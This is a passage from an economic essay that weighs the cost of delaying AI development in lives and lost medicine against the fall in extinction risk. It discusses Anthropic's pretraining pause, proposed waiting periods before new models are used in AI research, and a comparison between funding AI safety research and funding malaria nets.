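Counting years of life instead of lives usually favours delay. Most people who die of disease are old. If a new treatment gave them ten more years on average, and extinction would take 40 from the average person, the fall in risk needed to justify delay would be a quarter of the figure in the table. But if AI would give everyone who survives the same very long life, the old have as much to lose as the young, and the figure needs no such adjustment. A year's delay in AI might also delay medicine by less than a year, because clinical trials take time whoever designs the drug,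 and researchers can keep using existing models.

An average also doesn't show how the effect of delaying AI varies with age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in a given year, while an 80-year-old has around a 5% chance. If AI would abolish nearly all other causes of death, each should want to wait another year only if the wait lowers the risk from AI by more than their chance of dying in the meantime. If it lowered that risk by half a percentage point, waiting would improve the 20-year-old's chance of survival but substantially reduce the 80-year-old's.

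### Waiting to learn

The strongest economic argument for going slowly is that some damage can't be undone, which is why a year's study of the wetland was worth its cost. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this argument to the adoption of AI across an economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses, such as disinformation that harms democracy. If the disaster happens, some industries that switched cannot switch back.

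In one numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, which would take 20 years to appear on average. Half of the industries using the technology would then be unable to stop, and the yearly damage in each would be one to five times the industry's output. The estimated chance of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. The least dangerous industries should switch first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

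Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for their surprising conclusion that a better technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and when output will grow quickly for a long time, a short delay at the start sacrifices little by comparison. But companies will switch too early if they bear only part of the damage, which is a reason for taxing risky uses or keeping AI out of the most dangerous industries at first.

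This supports slow adoption much better than it supports a halt to research. It also depends on people learning about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more. In their model, each year without a disaster is evidence about the same danger, which is not true of AI while its abilities grow so fast. Finally, their planner counts only output and damage, and does not separately count the lives that better medicine would save, which dominate Jones's results.

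### Six weeks for two or three days

The AI Futures Project used its model to estimate that Anthropic's delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run and did not stop its research.

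*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may have given up a good part of its lead, even though the world gained little time.

By the same reasoning, the delay does patients little harm. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, a delay of two or three days would mean 34,000 to 51,000 more deaths, and a fall in extinction risk of 4 to 6 in a million would make up for them. Amodei said the purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The benefit depends on how well Anthropic does that work, and the 100 staff who changed jobs may matter more than the date.

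Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland expects the longer wait to delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and the 14-day wait to delay it by about four weeks if the rule lasts throughout the period of fastest progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimates do not independently confirm Lifland's. Such a rule seems to sacrifice little for what it achieves, because it restricts only the use of a new model in AI research and would let doctors and other customers use the model in the meantime.

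During a longer delay, competitors could overtake a developer that pauses. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leading developer can pause alone for about 12 months before a follower overtakes it, but that figure comes mostly from the model's assumption that catching up takes 12 months. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and wants a pause as soon as possible as a step towards an international agreement. A long delay therefore risks letting a less careful developer take the lead, and none of the figures for lost medicine includes that risk.

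### Time that nobody uses

A delay in AI development and a safety research programme can be worth more together than separately. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the risk from each month a powerful model is in use from the risk of each step to a stronger model. Slowing down leaves the risk of the steps unchanged and adds months in which existing models could do harm. A company that spends those months only on serving customers ends up slightly worse off, but the delay helps if the company uses it to learn how to make later models safer.

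Safety research also takes time, however much computing power it gets. In Gan's main scenario, the last and most dangerous model would pose about 57 times the monthly limit on risk if nobody had done any safety research. To meet the limit, research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with all of a company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the company needs at least 17 months.

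Gan's remedy relies on the growth of computing power, which quadruples every year in the scenario. A company that stops for a year can then repeat its planned development at full speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. In a cautious version, where safety research is only about as productive as the plan requires, customers lose all the value of AI services in the first two years and 13% over five years, while the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. If research is as productive as the main scenario assumes, the cheapest plan includes 7.5 months of learning, and customers lose 4.1% of the value.

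Those costs are modest next to such a fall in risk, but the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and most of the other inputs are also illustrative rather than measured. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could reduce it by at most one percentage point for a similar sacrifice. Gan does not convert lost services and risk into the same unit. The useful result is that one remedy depends on the other, which argues against Lomborg's division of labour when the danger arrives before the research is finished.

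### Ranking by benefit-cost ratio

So far the comparison has been between slowing AI and developing it faster. Research money has many more alternative uses, and Lomborg set up the Copenhagen Consensus to compare them. At its first meeting in 2004, specialists proposed projects on problems from malaria to civil war, other specialists criticised the proposals, and a panel of economists decided how they would spend a hypothetical $50 billion. In principle, the money goes first to the project with the highest benefit-cost ratio, then to the next on the list, until it runs out.

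The panel ranked controlling HIV and AIDS first, followed by providing vitamins and minerals to malnourished people, freeing trade and controlling malaria. It ranked three climate change proposals, including the Kyoto Protocol, last. Lomborg's book *Best Things First* (2023) recommends twelve policies for the poorer half of the world, including treating tuberculosis and improving care at childbirth. Neither list includes AI safety. Lomborg estimates that the twelve policies would cost about $35 billion a year, save 4.2 million lives a year and raise incomes by $1.1 trillion a year, for total benefits of $52 per dollar spent.

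Lomborg's ratio of 52 is higher than Shulman and Thornley's ratios for preventing catastrophes, which run from 1.6 to over 20, but the ratios use different values of life. Ranking projects by ratio makes sense only if they all use the same value. If each life were valued at $10 million, the 4.2 million lives alone would be worth about 1,200 times what the twelve policies cost, so Lomborg's ratio must rest on a far lower value. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Copenhagen review*, points out that every common way of converting health into money values a life in a poor country at less than one in a rich country.

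### Safety research beside malaria nets

Counting lives avoids that problem. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has estimated that saving a life with malaria nets costs roughly $5,000. At that price, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. Spending the same amount on safety research would have to lower the risk of extinction by 24 in a million to save as many of the 8.2 billion people now alive.

The 24 in a million needed to match nets is about eighty times the American break-even figure of 0.3 in a million, so a programme can easily be worth its cost to American taxpayers and still save far fewer lives than nets would for the same money. Of the published guesses about what $1 billion would achieve, only the forum participants' median of 217 in a million is above 24 in a million. It implies 1.8 million lives saved, compared with 82,000 for Greaves and MacAskill's 10 in a million and about 1,000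 for Jones's full model.

The ranking therefore depends mainly on the effect of spending, the input with the least evidence. But two value judgments can also reverse the ranking. If later generations together counted for nine times as much as everyone now alive, the required fall would be 2.4 in a million, and most of the guesses would be large enough. If the US government counted only American lives, it would rank safety research first as long as the research had any effect, because malaria nets save hardly any Americans.

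If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of deaths, delaying it by a year has to lower the risk by about 760 in a million to make up for the lives lost. That is roughly 30 times the reduction that $1 billion of research has to achieve to save as many lives as spending the money on nets. This is a good reason to try research first, provided there is time for it to work.

### A choice nobody is offered

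Other critics besides Tom Burke thought Lomborg was offering a false choice. Kathryn Schulz asked in *Grist* why he weighed the environment against hospitals and childcare rather than against defence spending or subsidies to industry. The British writer Mark Lynas asked why the money for saving lives in Ethiopia should not come from American missile defence. According to Quiggin, Lomborg left out military spending, advertising and cosmetic surgery because they are not meant to do good abroad. Quiggin replies that climate policy is not foreign aid either, since rich countries would also suffer from warming and the money to prevent it would come from across their economies.

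The evidence about where saved money goes supports the critics. The Danish government that made Lomborg head of a new institute repeatedly cut its foreign aid. Quiggin also accuses Lomborg of staying silent when an American development fund announced in 2002 had paid out nothing by the end of 2004. (Quiggin first made this claim about AIDS funding, then corrected it.) The method can also be fairly criticised, because a $50 billion budget and a demand for easily measured results favour small, separate projects over something like a better health system. The panel had five days to review 32 proposals.

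Lomborg replies, much as *The Economist* answered Burke, that budgets are finite, so governments have to rank causes even if they do not admit it, and an open ranking is better than a hidden one. He is right, but he often argued as if cancelling the lowest-ranked project would pay for the highest-ranked one, which does not follow from a ranking.

The calculation can account for this objection. If only a twentieth of the money withheld from safety research reached malaria nets, and the rest did no comparable good, spending $1 billion on safety would mean 10,000 fewer lives saved elsewhere instead of 200,000. The required reduction in risk would drop from 24 in a million to 1.2 in a million, and all the published guesses except Jones's would meet it. Assuming that only a twentieth of the money would reach the nets changes the result as much as assuming the research is twenty times as effective.

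### Where the money would otherwise go

The share of AI safety money that would otherwise go to other causes is highest in philanthropy. Coefficient Giving funds both global health and AI safety, so its staff can move a dollar from one to the other. The full comparison with malaria nets is therefore a fair test of its choices. It is less fair for a donor who became rich from AI and wants to give only to AI safety.

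The comparison is different when the money comes from taxes. If Congress rejected a programme costing $34 billion a year, the figure from Jones's shortcut, people would mostly spend the money on themselves, or the government would borrow less. The programme would then only have to beat ordinary consumption, which requires a benefit-cost ratio above 1. A minister who has to find the money within a fixed aid budget faces the harder test, and should say which projects will lose funding.

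Within AI companies, safety work mainly displaces other work on AI. Anthropic's 100 staff would otherwise have kept making models more capable, not handed out malaria nets, so moving them to safety gives up whatever those capabilities would have been worth to customers and patients. People who think AI is advancing too fast would count the lost capabilities as a further benefit.
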